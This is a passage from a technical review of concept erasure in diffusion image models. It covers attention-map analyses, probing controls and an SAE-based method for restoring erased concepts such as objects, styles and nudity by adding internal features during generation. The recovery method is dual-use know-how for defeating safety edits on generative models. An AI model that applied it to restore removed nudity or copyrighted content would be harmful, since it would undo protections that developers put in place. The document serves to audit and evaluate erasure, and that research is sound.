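Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, quantified the cross-attention maps and compared erasure methods. Their benchmark has 5,056 prompts that combine 79 everyday objects with sizes, colours and materials, such as "small red wooden car". They generated four images per prompt with each model and used image classifiers to check for the erased object. Target accuracy is the share of images that still contain the object, so a low figure means successful erasure.

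They compare this with a normalised attention spread, which is low when the weight for a word sits in one region and high when it scatters over the image. The main text doesn't give a formula. One common way to measure the same thing is to rescale the map so that its N entries p_i add up to one, and compute

spread = −Σ p_i log p_i / log N

On a 16×16 grid, a map with all its weight in one cell scores 0, a map spread evenly over 16 cells scores 0.5, and a uniform map scores 1. Because of the rescaling, the score doesn't depend on how much total attention the word gets, so a very faint map over a horse's body would score the same as a strong one of the same shape.

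In an unedited model, a word's attention map is usually compact when its object appears in the image and diffuse when the object is missing. Saha and colleagues found the reverse after erasure. Attention for the erased object's name stayed concentrated when the object was gone and scattered over irrelevant regions when it came back. Across six methods, they report a strong positive correlation between target accuracy and attention spread, but they give no coefficient in the main text, and six methods are few for a correlation.

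| Model | Target still present | Other concepts preserved | Attention for the erased word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.7% | 92.2% | Concentrated |
| UCE | 30.0% | 66.9% | More scattered, often over the background |
| SPM | 34.4% | 53.3% | More scattered, often over the background |
| RECE | 23.1% | 57.6% | Concentrated |

SPM attaches a small adapter for each erased concept. RECE starts from a UCE edit and adds more rounds of redirection. The difference between UCE and RECE presumably comes from these extra rounds, since both methods edit the same matrices.

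When erasure fails, the image still contains a horse, but the weight for "horse" lies largely on the background, so something other than that word seems to have helped place the horse. The closing markers are an obvious candidate, since they also carry information about the prompt. *Uni-AdaVD* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested their role in the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 by setting some of the value vectors to zero. Zeroing the vectors for the ordinary words removed Snoopy, while zeroing those for the closing markers worked better against nudity. A map for the named word alone is therefore a poor guide to nudity, and may be to any object whose name an edit has weakened.

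Like SPARE, these results show that the target's name can still have a compact map after successful erasure. They don't confirm that the map lies on a substitute, because spread measures how concentrated the attention weight is, not where it falls. The original model and a perfectly redirected one would both have low spread. SPARE does show the location, but only for a successful erasure, so it can't confirm the scattering that Saha and colleagues saw in failures.

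Saha and colleagues also found changes in the maps for words that nobody meant to erase. After "bench" was erased, a prompt for a wooden bench and a bird produced a wooden bird, because the attention weight for "wooden" had moved onto the bird. The second object wrongly took on the first one's attribute in 35% of images from the original model, compared with 52% for UCE, 57% for RECE and 61% for SPM. So even an edit that changes only the text's keys and values can disturb how the model assigns words to objects. Part of this may be unavoidable, since there is no longer a bench for "wooden" to describe and its weight has to fall somewhere.

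### Telling an unedited model to forget

In *Why Instruction-Based Unlearning Fails in Diffusion Models?*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) instead tested unlearning without changing any weights. They used a single prompt to ask ordinary diffusion models to forget a concept and then draw it. When the concept was Vincent van Gogh, the models still produced portraits of him and pictures in his style.

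To see why, they measured the attention mass, which is the share of attention that goes to the concept's words. At denoising step s it is

m(s) = (1/|Q|) Σ_q Σ_i A_s(q, i)

where q runs over the image positions Q and i over the words that name the concept. Averaging m(s) over all steps gives what they call the area under the curve. Unlike a rescaled spread, this measures how much attention a word gets and ignores where it falls.

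The instruction reduced the area by only 0.0041 on average across the concepts, with a median of 0.0025, which is less than half a percentage point of the available attention. The instruction's words also received a noticeable share, so the layers did process them, but the concept's words kept most of theirs. The prompt names the concept twice, which could keep its share high. The images hardly changed either, and their average CLIP similarity to the concept's name fell by about 0.0006.

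The text encoder explains much of this. Removing the concept's name from the forget prompt lowered the encoded prompt's similarity to the concept by 0.241, whereas removing words such as "forget" slightly raised it. The vector for "Gogh" therefore reached the original key and value matrices almost unaltered. In this experiment, the maps were a good indication of what the images showed, but they may not be after an edit to the value matrices.

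### The same map with different content

For example, an image position might attend to two tokens, "cat" and the closing marker, with scores of 1.39 and 0 after division by √d. The softmax turns these scores into weights of 0.8 and 0.2. Each token's value vector has two entries. The first pushes the image towards a cat and the second towards a dog. The marker's value vector is (0.6, 0.2) because the marker carries some information about the cat.

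| Model | Weight on "cat" | Value of "cat" | Weight on marker | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | (1, 0) | 0.2 | (0.92, 0.04) |
| Only the value of "cat" edited | 0.8 | (0, 1) | 0.2 | (0.12, 0.84) |
| Only the map for "cat" suppressed | 0 | (1, 0) | 1 | (0.6, 0.2) |

In the second row, the map is unchanged but the layer now adds a dog to the image, so anyone who looked only at the maps would think the edit had no effect.

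A value-only edit leaves a layer's attention map unchanged only while the layer receives the same image features. Once the first edited layer has changed those features toward a dog, later layers and later steps compute their queries from different features, and the map for "cat" will tend to follow the dog's outline. A value-only edit could therefore produce maps much like those in SPARE, where the map for the old word is bright over the new object. SPARE's maps are consistent with an edit to the keys, the values or both.

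Real models behave somewhat like the example. When Zhou and colleagues swapped the keys of a "cat" prompt and a "dog" prompt in FLUX, the animal changed little, but swapping the values turned one animal into the other. They show this with sample images, and FLUX mixes text and image differently from Stable Diffusion's U-Net.

For the U-Net itself, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Precise, Fast, and Low-cost Concept Erasure in Value Space*, built an erasure method that alters only the values, and does so during generation. From each token's value vector v it subtracts the part that points along the target's value vector v_t:

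v_new = v − (v_tᵀv / v_tᵀv_t) v_t

The layer then multiplies the new values by its attention map as usual. In the example, "cat" goes from (1, 0) to (0, 0) and the marker from (0.6, 0.2) to (0, 0.2), so the output is (0, 0.04). The position still gives 80% of its weight to "cat", and the word contributes nothing. (The full method also adjusts the strength of the subtraction for each token, to protect other concepts.)

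A better measurement would combine the attention map with the value vectors. *Localizing Concepts in Visual Autoregressive Models* (2026) does this for a different family of image generators. It multiplies the value vectors of a concept's words by their attention weights and sums the results over the heads. In the example, the contribution of "cat" would change from (0.8, 0) to (0, 0.8) after the value edit, revealing a substitution that isn't visible in the map. A researcher would also have to include the closing marker's contribution to detect the cat information it contains.

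### Training the map to vanish

Some erasure methods directly suppress the cross-attention map for the target concept. *Forget-Me-Not* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) adds noise to pictures of the target, runs the U-Net on them with a prompt that names it, and minimises the sum of the squared attention weights for the name over all cross-attention layers. Erasure can take as few as 35 training steps, or about 30 seconds. A blank map after such training mainly shows that the training met its objective.

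In the third row of the table, the weight on "cat" is zero, so all the attention goes to the closing marker, but the output still favours a cat. The value of "cat" is also still (1, 0), so it would affect the output again if anything restored the attention.

A layer's attention map depends on its queries and keys but not on its values, so the value matrix in the last cross-attention layer gets no gradient from this loss. Earlier value matrices get only an indirect gradient, through the features they pass to later layers. Training can therefore drive every map towards zero while barely changing the matrices that translate "cat" into image content.

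Zhang, Wang and colleagues define forgetting as separating a concept's prompts from its visual content, not as destroying that content. They measure it by searching for the text vector that best reproduces pictures of the concept, before and after the edit, and comparing each result with the vector for the concept's name. The cosine similarity fell from 0.943 to 0.848 for Elon Musk, from 0.877 to 0.808 for "horse", and from 0.916 to 0.684 for Van Gogh. For at least the first two, the vector found in the edited model was still fairly close to the name's, though it's hard to say how close 0.8 is without a figure for an unrelated concept. The score also doesn't record whether the vector makes the edited model draw the concept.

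In independent tests, Forget-Me-Not often failed to remove objects. Lu and colleagues, who developed MACE, used Forget-Me-Not to erase ten object classes one at a time. A classifier still recognised the erased class in 96.96% of images, compared with 98.63% for the original model. The researchers did not measure attention maps, so the maps may have persisted, or they may have vanished while the model kept drawing the objects. In the benchmark results that Mola and colleagues list, the method did better on styles, removing 88% of them compared with 46% of objects.

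MACE also suppresses maps, after first clearing traces of the target from the other words in the prompt. The loss for its add-on is

Σ_i Σ_l ‖A_{t,l}^i ⊙ M‖²

where i runs over the target's tokens, l over the layers, and M is a mask that covers the object in each of eight training images. In the same test of ten classes, the classifier recognised the erased class in only 8.49% of MACE's images, and in 2.22% when the class was "cat". The mask matters for reading the maps. The loss penalises attention to "cat" on the animal's body and nowhere else, so a MACE model could have a map for "cat" that is bright over the background. A high spread in such a model might come from the training objective and reveal little about what the model still knows.

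Lu and colleagues also tried training only the keys or only the values while erasing 100 celebrities. With 50 training steps per celebrity, the results were as follows:

| Matrices trained | Erased celebrities still recognised | Other celebrities recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Keys only | 12.72% | 80.54% |
| Values only | 0.77% | 38.65% |
| Both | 4.31% | 84.56% |

A layer's values don't affect its own attention map, so training the values alone can lower the maps only by changing the features that later layers receive. This removed the celebrities almost completely but also did the most damage to other people's faces, which suggests that it lowered the loss by degrading faces in general. Two models trained against the same map loss can therefore retain very different amounts of knowledge.

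Newer methods suppress the target's attention map during generation. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) first weakens the target in the text vectors, then runs each denoising step twice. The first pass uses a threshold to find the tokens that still carry the target, which can include words that don't name it, and adds up their attention at each position to get a gate G. The second pass multiplies those tokens' weights by 1 − G, so if only one token is found and its weight is 0.8, the weight drops to 0.16. *ACE* (2025) adds a learned gate that scales down the keys and values of the target's tokens, and suggests that a developer could switch it on and off. Such a gate blocks the word but doesn't remove what the later layers would do with it.

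## What the U-Net's intermediate activations still encode

Cross-attention maps do not show what the convolutions and self-attention layers compute. These layers also help generate the image, and most erasure methods do not edit them. If an erased model still forms anything catlike, it should appear in these layers' activations.

### How to record and compare activations

A researcher first chooses which layer and denoising step to examine. The middle block of Stable Diffusion 1.4 outputs 1,280 numbers at each of its 64 positions, which makes 81,920 numbers per step and about four million over a 50-step run. Averaging over the positions (pooling) reduces each step to 1,280 numbers. Pooling makes a cat on the left of the picture comparable with a cat on the right, but it discards the layout, and a small cat in a corner may hardly change the average.

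According to *Decoding Diffusion* (2024), these activations depend mainly on the prompt, the denoising step and the random seed, which fixes the starting noise. Comparisons between models therefore usually start from the same noise. Shi and colleagues, for instance, give the original and erased models the same prompts and seeds, and pool over both positions and steps when they compare whole blocks. After the first step, however, the two models have different latents, so later differences in activation may come from differences in the images being formed.

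The simplest comparison is the distance between the two models' activations. It covers every kind of difference at once, including many that have nothing to do with cats. A projection is more specific. It uses the concept contrast, which is the difference in activation between two prompts that differ only in the target word. If h̄_cat and h̄_dog are the original model's average activations for such prompts, any activation h gets the score

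s(h) = (h − h̄_dog) · (h̄_cat − h̄_dog) / ‖h̄_cat − h̄_dog‖²

The average cat activation scores 1 and the average dog activation scores 0.

The third method is a linear probe, a small classifier trained on recorded activations. In the form that Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, use for language models, it computes

p = softmax(A h + b)

where A has one row of weights per class, b holds one offset per class, and p gives the probability of each class. With two classes, this amounts to a weighted sum of the activation's entries and a threshold.

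The two-dimensional UCE example shows how much the three results can differ. The original outputs were (1, 0) for "cat" and (0, 1) for "dog", and the edit moved "cat" to about (0.09, 0.91). The new cat output is 1.29 from the old one, almost as far as the 1.41 between the original cat and dog. The projection score is 0.09, so about a tenth of the contrast remains. The probe's accuracy depends on how much the outputs vary for other reasons, such as the starting noise. If each entry varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.3, the best linear probe tells the erased model's cat and dog outputs apart 58% of the time, little better than guessing. With a standard deviation of 0.03, it succeeds 98% of the time, even though the edit removed about nine tenths of the contrast.

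The result also depends on which model supplies the probe's training data. A probe trained on the original model's outputs would put (0.09, 0.91) on the dog side of its boundary. Reusing that probe tests whether cats and dogs still differ in the same way as before. Training a new probe on the erased model's outputs tests for any remaining difference, even one that has changed form.

### What activations represent before erasure

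*Diffusion Models already have a Semantic Latent Space* (Kwon, Jeong and Uh, 2022) provides the main reason to look at the middle block. Changing only the middle-block activations of a frozen, trained diffusion model altered the content of the image in a controlled way. The paper calls the space of these activations h-space. The same change has a similar effect on different images (homogeneity) and at different denoising steps, a larger change has a stronger effect (linearity), and the changes do little damage to the images (robustness). The models tested each generate a single kind of image, such as faces, dogs or churches, and do not include Stable Diffusion.

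*Beyond Surface Statistics* (Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2023) trained linear probes on the outputs of all sixteen self-attention layers of Stable Diffusion 1.4 itself, at each of 15 denoising steps. One set of probes was trained to predict which pixels of the finished image would belong to the main object, and another to estimate depth. Other networks produced the labels by analysing the finished images. The training set had 246 generated images, and the test set had 371 others.

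The object masks were scored by the Dice coefficient, which is twice the overlap of two masks divided by the sum of their areas. A score of 1 is a perfect match. At the last step, probes on the up blocks averaged 0.85. The best probe on a network with random weights reached 0.30. A probe could already outline the object at the second step, when the decoded picture still looks like noise to a person.

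Chen and colleagues then tested whether the model uses this information. During the first five steps, they adjusted the activations until the probe's predicted mask moved sideways, then let the model finish the image. The median overlap between the shifted mask and the object in the new image was 0.69, compared with 0.46 without the intervention. This is strong evidence that the activations help to place objects. But the evidence concerns position and depth, and a model can represent where an object is without representing that it is a cat.

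Probes can also detect properties of the object. *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reports that linear classifiers applied to Stable Diffusion's hidden activations identify gender, age and race with high accuracy, and that accuracy rises as the image becomes cleaner. A researcher who records activations at only one early step might therefore miss an attribute that is easy to detect later.

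### Recognising a concept in new wording

Most erasure edits start from the target concept's name. *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Subspaces in Diffusion Models* (Moon, Jun and colleagues, 2026) tests how well a concept's text embeddings represent it compared with the activations it causes. The tests used unedited Stable Diffusion 1.5, so they measure how the model represents a concept before erasure, not what remains afterward.

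For each artist, cartoon character or celebrity, Moon and colleagues wrote six short prompts, such as "painting by Van Gogh" and "art by Van Gogh". They recorded the prompts' text embeddings and, separately, the outputs of the cross-attention layers over ten denoising steps from ten different starting noises. From each set of recordings, they computed a basis, a small group of directions that accounts for 95% of the variation. They projected the recordings onto this basis and trained a two-class linear probe on the results, using logistic regression. The positive examples came from the six prompts, and the negative examples came from the same templates with nine other names from the same category.

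The test prompts described the target in more varied and natural ways. Recall is the share of them that the classifier assigned to the target:

| Basis | Artists | Characters | Celebrities | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text embeddings, 6 vectors | 10.7% | 16.0% | 9.3% | 12.0% |
| Activations, 6 vectors | 58.0% | 67.5% | 67.4% | 64.3% |
| Activations, 600 vectors | 58.8% | 68.8% | 70.0% | 65.8% |

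Six activation vectors do almost as well as 600, so the advantage doesn't come from having more data. But a classifier that accepted every prompt would have 100% recall, and Moon and colleagues give no false-positive rate. Some of the gap could therefore come from a more permissive classifier.

A real gap is plausible because text embeddings are fixed before denoising begins, whereas cross-attention outputs also depend on the image features. Once a Van Gogh painting has started to form, its features may be similar however the prompt is worded, so the classifier may be recognising the emerging picture as much as the words. An erased model that no longer generates Van Gogh paintings would lack this source of information, so the 65.8% does not measure how much an erased model retains.

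An edit computed from a few phrasings of a name will probably miss some of the ways the model invokes the concept. Moon and colleagues checked this by building erasers from a text basis and from an activation basis. The target still appeared in 39.2% of images after the text-based edit and in 13.9% after the activation-based one, while both preserved related concepts about equally well. When the activations came from a single denoising step, the target appeared in 74.1% of images, about as often as in the unedited model. The directions that represent a concept evidently change during denoising, so a search for residues at only one step could miss some of them.

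In a test on Pikachu, Moon and colleagues replaced the templates with natural prompts and increased the number of prompts from six to 50. The text-based edit became better at removing Pikachu but worse at preserving other characters. The activation-based edit removed Pikachu with only a few natural prompts, and it preserved other characters better as they added more.

### Erased models that stay close to Van Gogh

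*On the Vulnerability of Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Beerens, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) compares activations in original and erased models. The models with Van Gogh erased are all based on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and come from six methods: ESD, Forget-Me-Not, concept ablation, SPM, UCE and AdvUnlearn, which edits the text encoder instead of the U-Net. The researchers recorded activations during denoising in the middle block ("mid.0") and a late downsampling block ("down.2.1"). The activations form a trajectory over the denoising steps, and the researchers measured its distance from the trajectory of the original model given the prompt "a painting in the style of van gogh".

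To calibrate the distances, they also ran the original model with a similar prompt, "a painting of starry night by van gogh", with an unrelated prompt about a sports car, and with a different seed. All other runs used the same seed. Given the ordinary Van Gogh prompt, the erased models didn't generate Van Gogh-style images, but their trajectories were much closer to the original model's than those from an unrelated prompt.

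Beerens and colleagues conclude, partly from other experiments, that erasure changes how the U-Net responds to text without removing information from the network. The trajectories fit that conclusion but support it only weakly. The sports-car run shows that a shared seed isn't enough to make two trajectories close, but the erased and original models' pictures share more than a seed. The prompt is still for a painting in some style, and the erased model presumably still produces one, whereas a photograph of a sports car differs in subject, medium and composition.

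A better reference would be the original model's trajectory from the same noise when prompted for a painting in the style of Monet, or in no particular style. If the erased model's trajectory is no closer to the original model's Van Gogh trajectory than these are, its closeness shows only that both models are generating a painting. Redirection predicts this result. For example, if the anchor is "art", the erased model should follow the original model's trajectory for "art", which may already lie near the one for Van Gogh.

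The choice of layer may also matter. Beerens and colleagues looked near the middle block partly because, they say, most of the methods modify weights there. UCE modifies all sixteen cross-attention layers, nine of which come after the middle block. If those later layers add most of a painter's brushwork and colour, the trajectories could match in the middle block and diverge only later.

*Pruning for Robust Concept Erasing in Diffusion Models* (2024) identifies individual neurons associated with a concept in the U-Net's convolutional blocks and shows that some of them become inactive in the erased model. Adversarial prompts could reactivate them, so the edit had not destroyed the neurons or all the inputs that drive them.

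Activations can follow similar trajectories before and after erasure even if erasure silences some neurons. If a pooled activation has 1,280 entries, all equal to one, and erasure sets 20 of them to zero, the cosine similarity between the old and new activations is still 0.99. If those 20 entries carried most of the information about Van Gogh's style, a distance over the whole block would barely reflect their loss. Shi and colleagues use sparse features partly to separate such changes from the rest.

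### Four erased objects, four clusters

In *TINA* (2026), Xiang, Zhang and colleagues removed the text from the comparison. They took four objects that ESD had erased from Stable Diffusion 1.4: a church, a parachute, a garbage truck and a tench (a freshwater fish). For each object, they derived 50 starting latents from images of it and ran them through the erased model with an empty prompt. They recorded the activations of the last convolutional block in the middle block and pooled them over positions, which gave 200 vectors.

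t-SNE arranges these vectors on a flat map so that close neighbours tend to stay close. Mapped this way, the starting latents showed little grouping by object, but the activations formed four distinct clusters, one per object. The prompt was empty, so the word "church" can't have produced these clusters.

Xiang and colleagues first wrote that the clusters confirm the visual knowledge persists. In the extended version, *TINA+* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), they write only that the result is consistent with the activation of residual representations. The weaker wording is right because the test itself supplied information about the objects. A starting latent derived from a picture of a church contains information about that picture, even if it looks like noise. The lack of clusters among the latents doesn't rule this out, since t-SNE works from distances between whole vectors and can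 miss information spread thinly over their 16,384 entries. The U-Net may turn that information into a form that shows up in a pooled average.

The information may be about the object's usual surroundings rather than the object itself. Parachutes usually appear against the sky and garbage trucks on streets, so a network that recognised only sky and street could separate these two sets of pictures without encoding anything about parachutes or trucks.

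Another weakness of the design is that each object went through its own erased model, so the four groups of activations come from networks with different weights. Two networks can produce different average activations for the same input, so the clusters might partly reflect which network produced each vector. Feeding all 200 latents to all four models would test this. If the church latents still formed a group in both the tench-erased model and the church-erased model, differences between the networks could not explain it.

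An untrained network would help measure how much the input contributes, but the clustering analysis in *TINA+* doesn't include one as a control. Elsewhere in the paper, Xiang and colleagues found that even a U-Net with random weights can reproduce recognisable target pictures when the method for preparing the latents is too permissive.

### What a probe on an erased model would have to rule out

An obvious next experiment is to train linear probes on every layer of an erased U-Net and compare their accuracy with that of probes on the original model at each denoising step. Nobody appears to have published this comparison. Chen and colleagues and Moon and colleagues probed unedited models, and the studies of erased models rely on distances, t-SNE maps or sparse features.

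High accuracy in such an experiment may only mean that the probe is detecting which word the prompt contained. Even a layer that multiplied its text input by a matrix of random numbers would almost always give different outputs for "cat" and "dog". Chen and colleagues' random network did poorly because the outline of a future object, unlike the identity of a word in the prompt, isn't available in the input in any simple form.

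Hewitt and Liang devised a control for a similar problem in language models. They trained probes to label words by part of speech, using activations from the language model ELMo. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same in every sentence, so a probe could succeed only by memorising each word's label. They define selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the part-of-speech task minus its accuracy on the control task.

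| Probe | Real task | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes look equally good on the real task, but the second could have reached most of its score by memorising words. Selectivity also changed which layer looked better: the linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Plotting probe accuracy across the U-Net's blocks could mislead in the same way, by showing where word identity is easiest to read instead of where the network represents cats.

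For an erased model, the control needs more than two words. With only "cat" and "dog", random labels either reproduce the original task, perhaps with the labels swapped, or give both words the same label. A researcher could use many names for cats and dogs, such as "tabby", "Siamese", "poodle" and "beagle". The real task would be to separate the cats from the dogs, and the control would be to separate the same names into two random groups. A stricter version would hold some names back for testing, so that memorising the others doesn't help.

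*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need baselines but objects to control tasks because random labels may create a trivial task, unlike anything in real language, that is best solved by pure memorisation. Such a control measures the probe's ability to memorise and can't show how much of a successful result comes from general features that any trained network would have.

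That takes a network trained without the concept. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, provide this baseline for image classifiers, where retraining is cheap. They removed the class "airplane" from networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, and compared the results with networks trained from scratch without airplanes. They then trained linear probes, with the original labels, on the features just before each network's output layer. These are some of their results:

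| Network | Airplanes recognised by the network | Airplanes recognised by the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% | 98.2% |
| Retrained without airplanes | 0% | 45.1% |
| Unlearned with SCRUB | 0% | 46.0% |
| Unlearned with SSD | 0% | 70.2% |
| Unlearned with Amnesiac | 0% | 74.7% |
| Unlearned with POUR-P | 0% | 83.4% |

A probe identified 45.1% of airplanes from the features of a network that had never trained on airplanes. The network had learned features from birds, ships and trucks, and the probe was trained on labelled airplanes. Only accuracy above this baseline is therefore evidence of retained information. The margin is 38 points after POUR-P and almost zero after SCRUB.

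Matching the baseline doesn't prove the two networks are alike. On CKA, which measures similarity between whole sets of features, the SCRUB network scored 0.52 against the retrained ones for airplane pictures, while a separate retrained network scored 0.80. SCRUB also didn't reliably remove the target class in larger networks and on harder datasets.

*Machine Unlearning in Hyperbolic vs. Euclidean Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) describes a closer parallel to redirection, in models that match pictures with captions. Unlearning disrupted the link between pictures of the forgotten class and the corresponding text, but the pictures remained linearly separable. However, those models receive the picture as input, whereas an erased diffusion model has to create one from a prompt, and good features for recognising a cat in a photograph don't guarantee the ability to draw one.

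Even a well-controlled probe does not show whether the network uses the information the probe reads. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a test by Elazar and colleagues, who used a probe to find the direction that carries a property in a language model, removed that direction, and measured how much the model's performance changed. An image model with cats erased already generates no cats, so the researcher has to do the opposite and strengthen the cat direction to see whether a cat appears.

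## Comparing internal features before and after erasure, and putting the missing ones back

In SAE-Audit (November 2026), Shi and colleagues tried to bring erased concepts back by strengthening them inside the network. They looked for parts of the original model's activations that respond to cats and weaken after erasure. They then took the original model's response and added it to the erased model's activations, without changing the erased model's weights or the prompt, and counted the cats in the images.

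### What a sparse autoencoder does

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small network that tries to separate the different things that an activation represents. It rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. For the activation h at one image position, with its entries rescaled to a common scale, the SAE computes

z = TopK(ReLU(W_e (h − b_d) + b_e))

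ĥ = W_d z + b_d

The matrix W_e turns the activation into a long list of feature scores. ReLU sets the negative scores to zero, and TopK keeps only the K largest. Each column of W_d is the direction of one feature. The SAE multiplies each direction by its score and adds the results to get ĥ, its reconstruction of h. The vectors b_d and b_e are learned offsets. Training minimises the squared difference between h and ĥ and uses no labels, so a feature for fur or pointed ears emerges only if it helps to reconstruct activations.

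Shi and colleagues keep the 32 largest scores and give the dictionary four times as many features as the activation has entries. An activation with 1,280 entries therefore has 5,120 possible features, of which at most 32 are active at any position.

They train each SAE on the original model only, then apply it to both models. Both models then share a set of features, so a value measured in one can be inserted into the other. But the SAE has no features for anything new in the erased model. If an edit moved the information about cats to a new direction, as a rotation would, the old cat features would stop responding and the information would seem to be gone. On held-out images, the SAEs explained an average of 51% of the variance in the original model's activations and 45% in the erased models', so the comparison misses about half of the variation.

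### Finding the features that weaken

The prompts come in pairs, such as "a photo of a cat on a busy city sidewalk" and the same sentence with "dog". Each concept has five scene types with four pairs each, and each pair is run with ten starting noises, for 200 combinations. A combination counts only if the original model draws a cat for the cat prompt and no cat for the dog prompt, and the erased model draws no cat for the cat prompt. With cats erased by UCE, 166 of the 200 combinations met these conditions. Three scene types are used to find the features, one to set the strength of the intervention, and one to test it.

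For each feature i, Shi and colleagues take its average score for the cat prompt minus its average score for the dog prompt, which gives a concept contrast d_i. The mean of d_i over the prompt pairs is μ_N,i in the original model and μ_E,i in the erased one. Two further numbers summarise the feature:

A_i = |μ_N,i| / (Std(d_N,i) + ε)

R_i = sign(μ_N,i) · μ_E,i / (|μ_N,i| + ε), limited to the range from 0 to 1

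A measures how reliably the feature distinguishes cats from dogs in the original model. R is the share of that contrast which persists after erasure, with 0 also covering contrasts that have changed sign. The small number ε prevents division by zero. Features are ranked by A(1 − R), so the top of the list goes to those with a reliable contrast that has largely disappeared. Two invented features show how this works:

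| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean contrast in the original model | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Standard deviation of that contrast | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Mean contrast in the erased model | 0.08 | 0.54 |
| Specificity A | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Persistence R | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Ranking score A(1 − R) | 1.8 | 0.2 |

Both features distinguish cats from dogs equally well in the original model, but only Feature 1 has lost most of its contrast, so it ranks far higher.

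After erasure, the selected features also carried little information about the target on held-out scenes. Shi and colleagues measured how well each feature ranked target prompts above their counterparts. The average score was 0.75 in the original models and 0.55 in the erased ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is one of the few direct measurements of what can be decoded after erasure, but it covers only features chosen because they had weakened.

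Some of the weakening could come from differences between the latents, since a feature that responds to a half-formed cat has less to respond to once the erased model's latent contains no cat. To control for this, Shi and colleagues also compared the models on the same latent, timestep and text conditioning, for cats erased with UCE. The median persistence of the selected features was still only 0.10, 0.03 and 0.13 in the three blocks they examined, so the edit weakens these features even when the latent is the same. But when they ranked the features again under these matched conditions, the new top ten in each block shared only two, two and four features with the old one. Nobody has yet generated images with the features from the new lists.

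### Adding the original response back

SAE-Audit chooses three of the U-Net's 38 blocks for each case and ten features in each. During generation, it changes the activation h at those blocks to

h′ = h + α σ ⊙ (W_d π)

π holds the original model's mean contrast μ_N for the ten selected features and zero for the rest. In the invented example, Feature 1 would contribute 0.80 times its direction and Feature 2 would contribute nothing. The factor σ undoes the rescaling of the entries, and α is the strength, which Shi and colleagues choose from seven values between 0.5 and 32. Each block receives the same vector at every image position, at all 50 denoising steps and for every prompt. The vector is added only when the model makes its prediction with the prompt, so guidance multiplies its effect on the image by 7.5.

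The matched random control uses the same values and the same strength but assigns the values to other features, chosen at random.

When the selected features were added to a model from which UCE had erased cats, a classifier found a cat in 76% of the 38 test images. It found none with the random features or in the erased model's own images. However, the cat test scenes were all close-ups and came from only four prompts. A vector that pushes every position towards "cat" may work best when the animal fills the frame.

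### Results for 67 pairs of concepts and methods

The full study combines six erasure methods with 13 concepts: four objects, four painters' styles, four copyrighted characters or logos, and nudity. Eleven of the 78 combinations, seven of them involving SPEED, had too few eligible images, mainly because the erased model still drew the concept from an ordinary prompt. Shi and colleagues count each of the remaining 67 combinations as recovered if the selected features beat the random ones by at least 20 percentage points and the difference is statistically significant in a paired test.

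They chose the blocks using two rankings and ran every case with both. The "contrast" ranking favours blocks where the difference between target and counterpart is most consistent across prompts. The "relative" ranking favours blocks where this difference is largest compared with the block's usual activation.

| Concepts | Cases | Recovered, contrast ranking | Recovered, relative ranking | Recovered with at least one |
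|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 23 | 15 | 20 | 21 |
| Nudity | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Styles | 19 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Copyrighted content | 20 | 3 | 7 | 9 |
| All | 67 | 22 | 37 | 40 |

Recovery was common for objects and nudity (26 of 28 cases) and much rarer for styles and copyrighted content (14 of 39). The total of 40 recoveries is generous because each case had two chances on the same test scenes. Shi and colleagues call all these results exploratory, partly because they had seen some test results before settling details of the method.

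A detector can also count a concept as recovered when the image shows much less than the prompt described. With the relative ranking, bicycles came back in every test image for all five methods. The prompts described a person with a bicycle, but only 1% of the images still showed a person, because bicycle frames filled the picture. By a measure based on CLIP similarity, 31 of the 40 recovered cases kept the scene.

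In all five cases where a style was recovered, it was that of Seurat, who painted in small dots. Shi and colleagues rescored two of these cases after giving the classifier one more label, "a pointillist painting". The success rate fell from 94% to 19% for ESD-x and from 78% to 22% for UCE. The rate for the original model's Seurat images fell only from 88% to 75% in the first case and stayed at 89% in the second, so the intervention had mostly restored the dotted technique.

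Images that narrowly failed the test often contained parts of the target, such as cat fur covering a wall, box-shaped buildings in place of trucks, or Pikachu's ears and cheek marks on the white animal that the erased model drew instead. A vector that is the same at every position can't specify where the parts belong.

The effect of timing fits the way images form, from coarse structure to detail. In an earlier set of 72 runs, adding the features only during the first 25 steps succeeded in 19% of images on average, compared with 24% for all 50 steps and 9% for the last 25. Seurat under ESD-x showed the opposite pattern, with 6% for the first 25 steps and 88% for the last 25. Seurat's dots are a surface texture, so they could plausibly form late.

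The intervention recovered only 5 of the 13 cases for ESD-u, compared with 35 of 54 for the methods that edit cross-attention. All five recoveries depended on the relative ranking.

### What the control arms rule out

A returning cat means little if any push of the same size would produce one. Shi and colleagues therefore added other directions to the same 67 erased models. One of these alternatives borrows its choice of features from SAeUron, an erasure method that suppresses SAE features during generation. With the blocks from the relative ranking, the detectors found the target in the following shares of test images:

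| What was added | Objects | Styles | Copyrighted content | Nudity | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features that weakened | 68% | 24% | 17% | 66% | 40% |
| Features chosen by SAeUron's score | 62% | 22% | 20% | 21% | 35% |
| Features with the largest contrast | 57% | 8% | 0% | 5% | 22% |
| The whole contrast, without an SAE | 20% | 37% | 4% | 18% | 20% |
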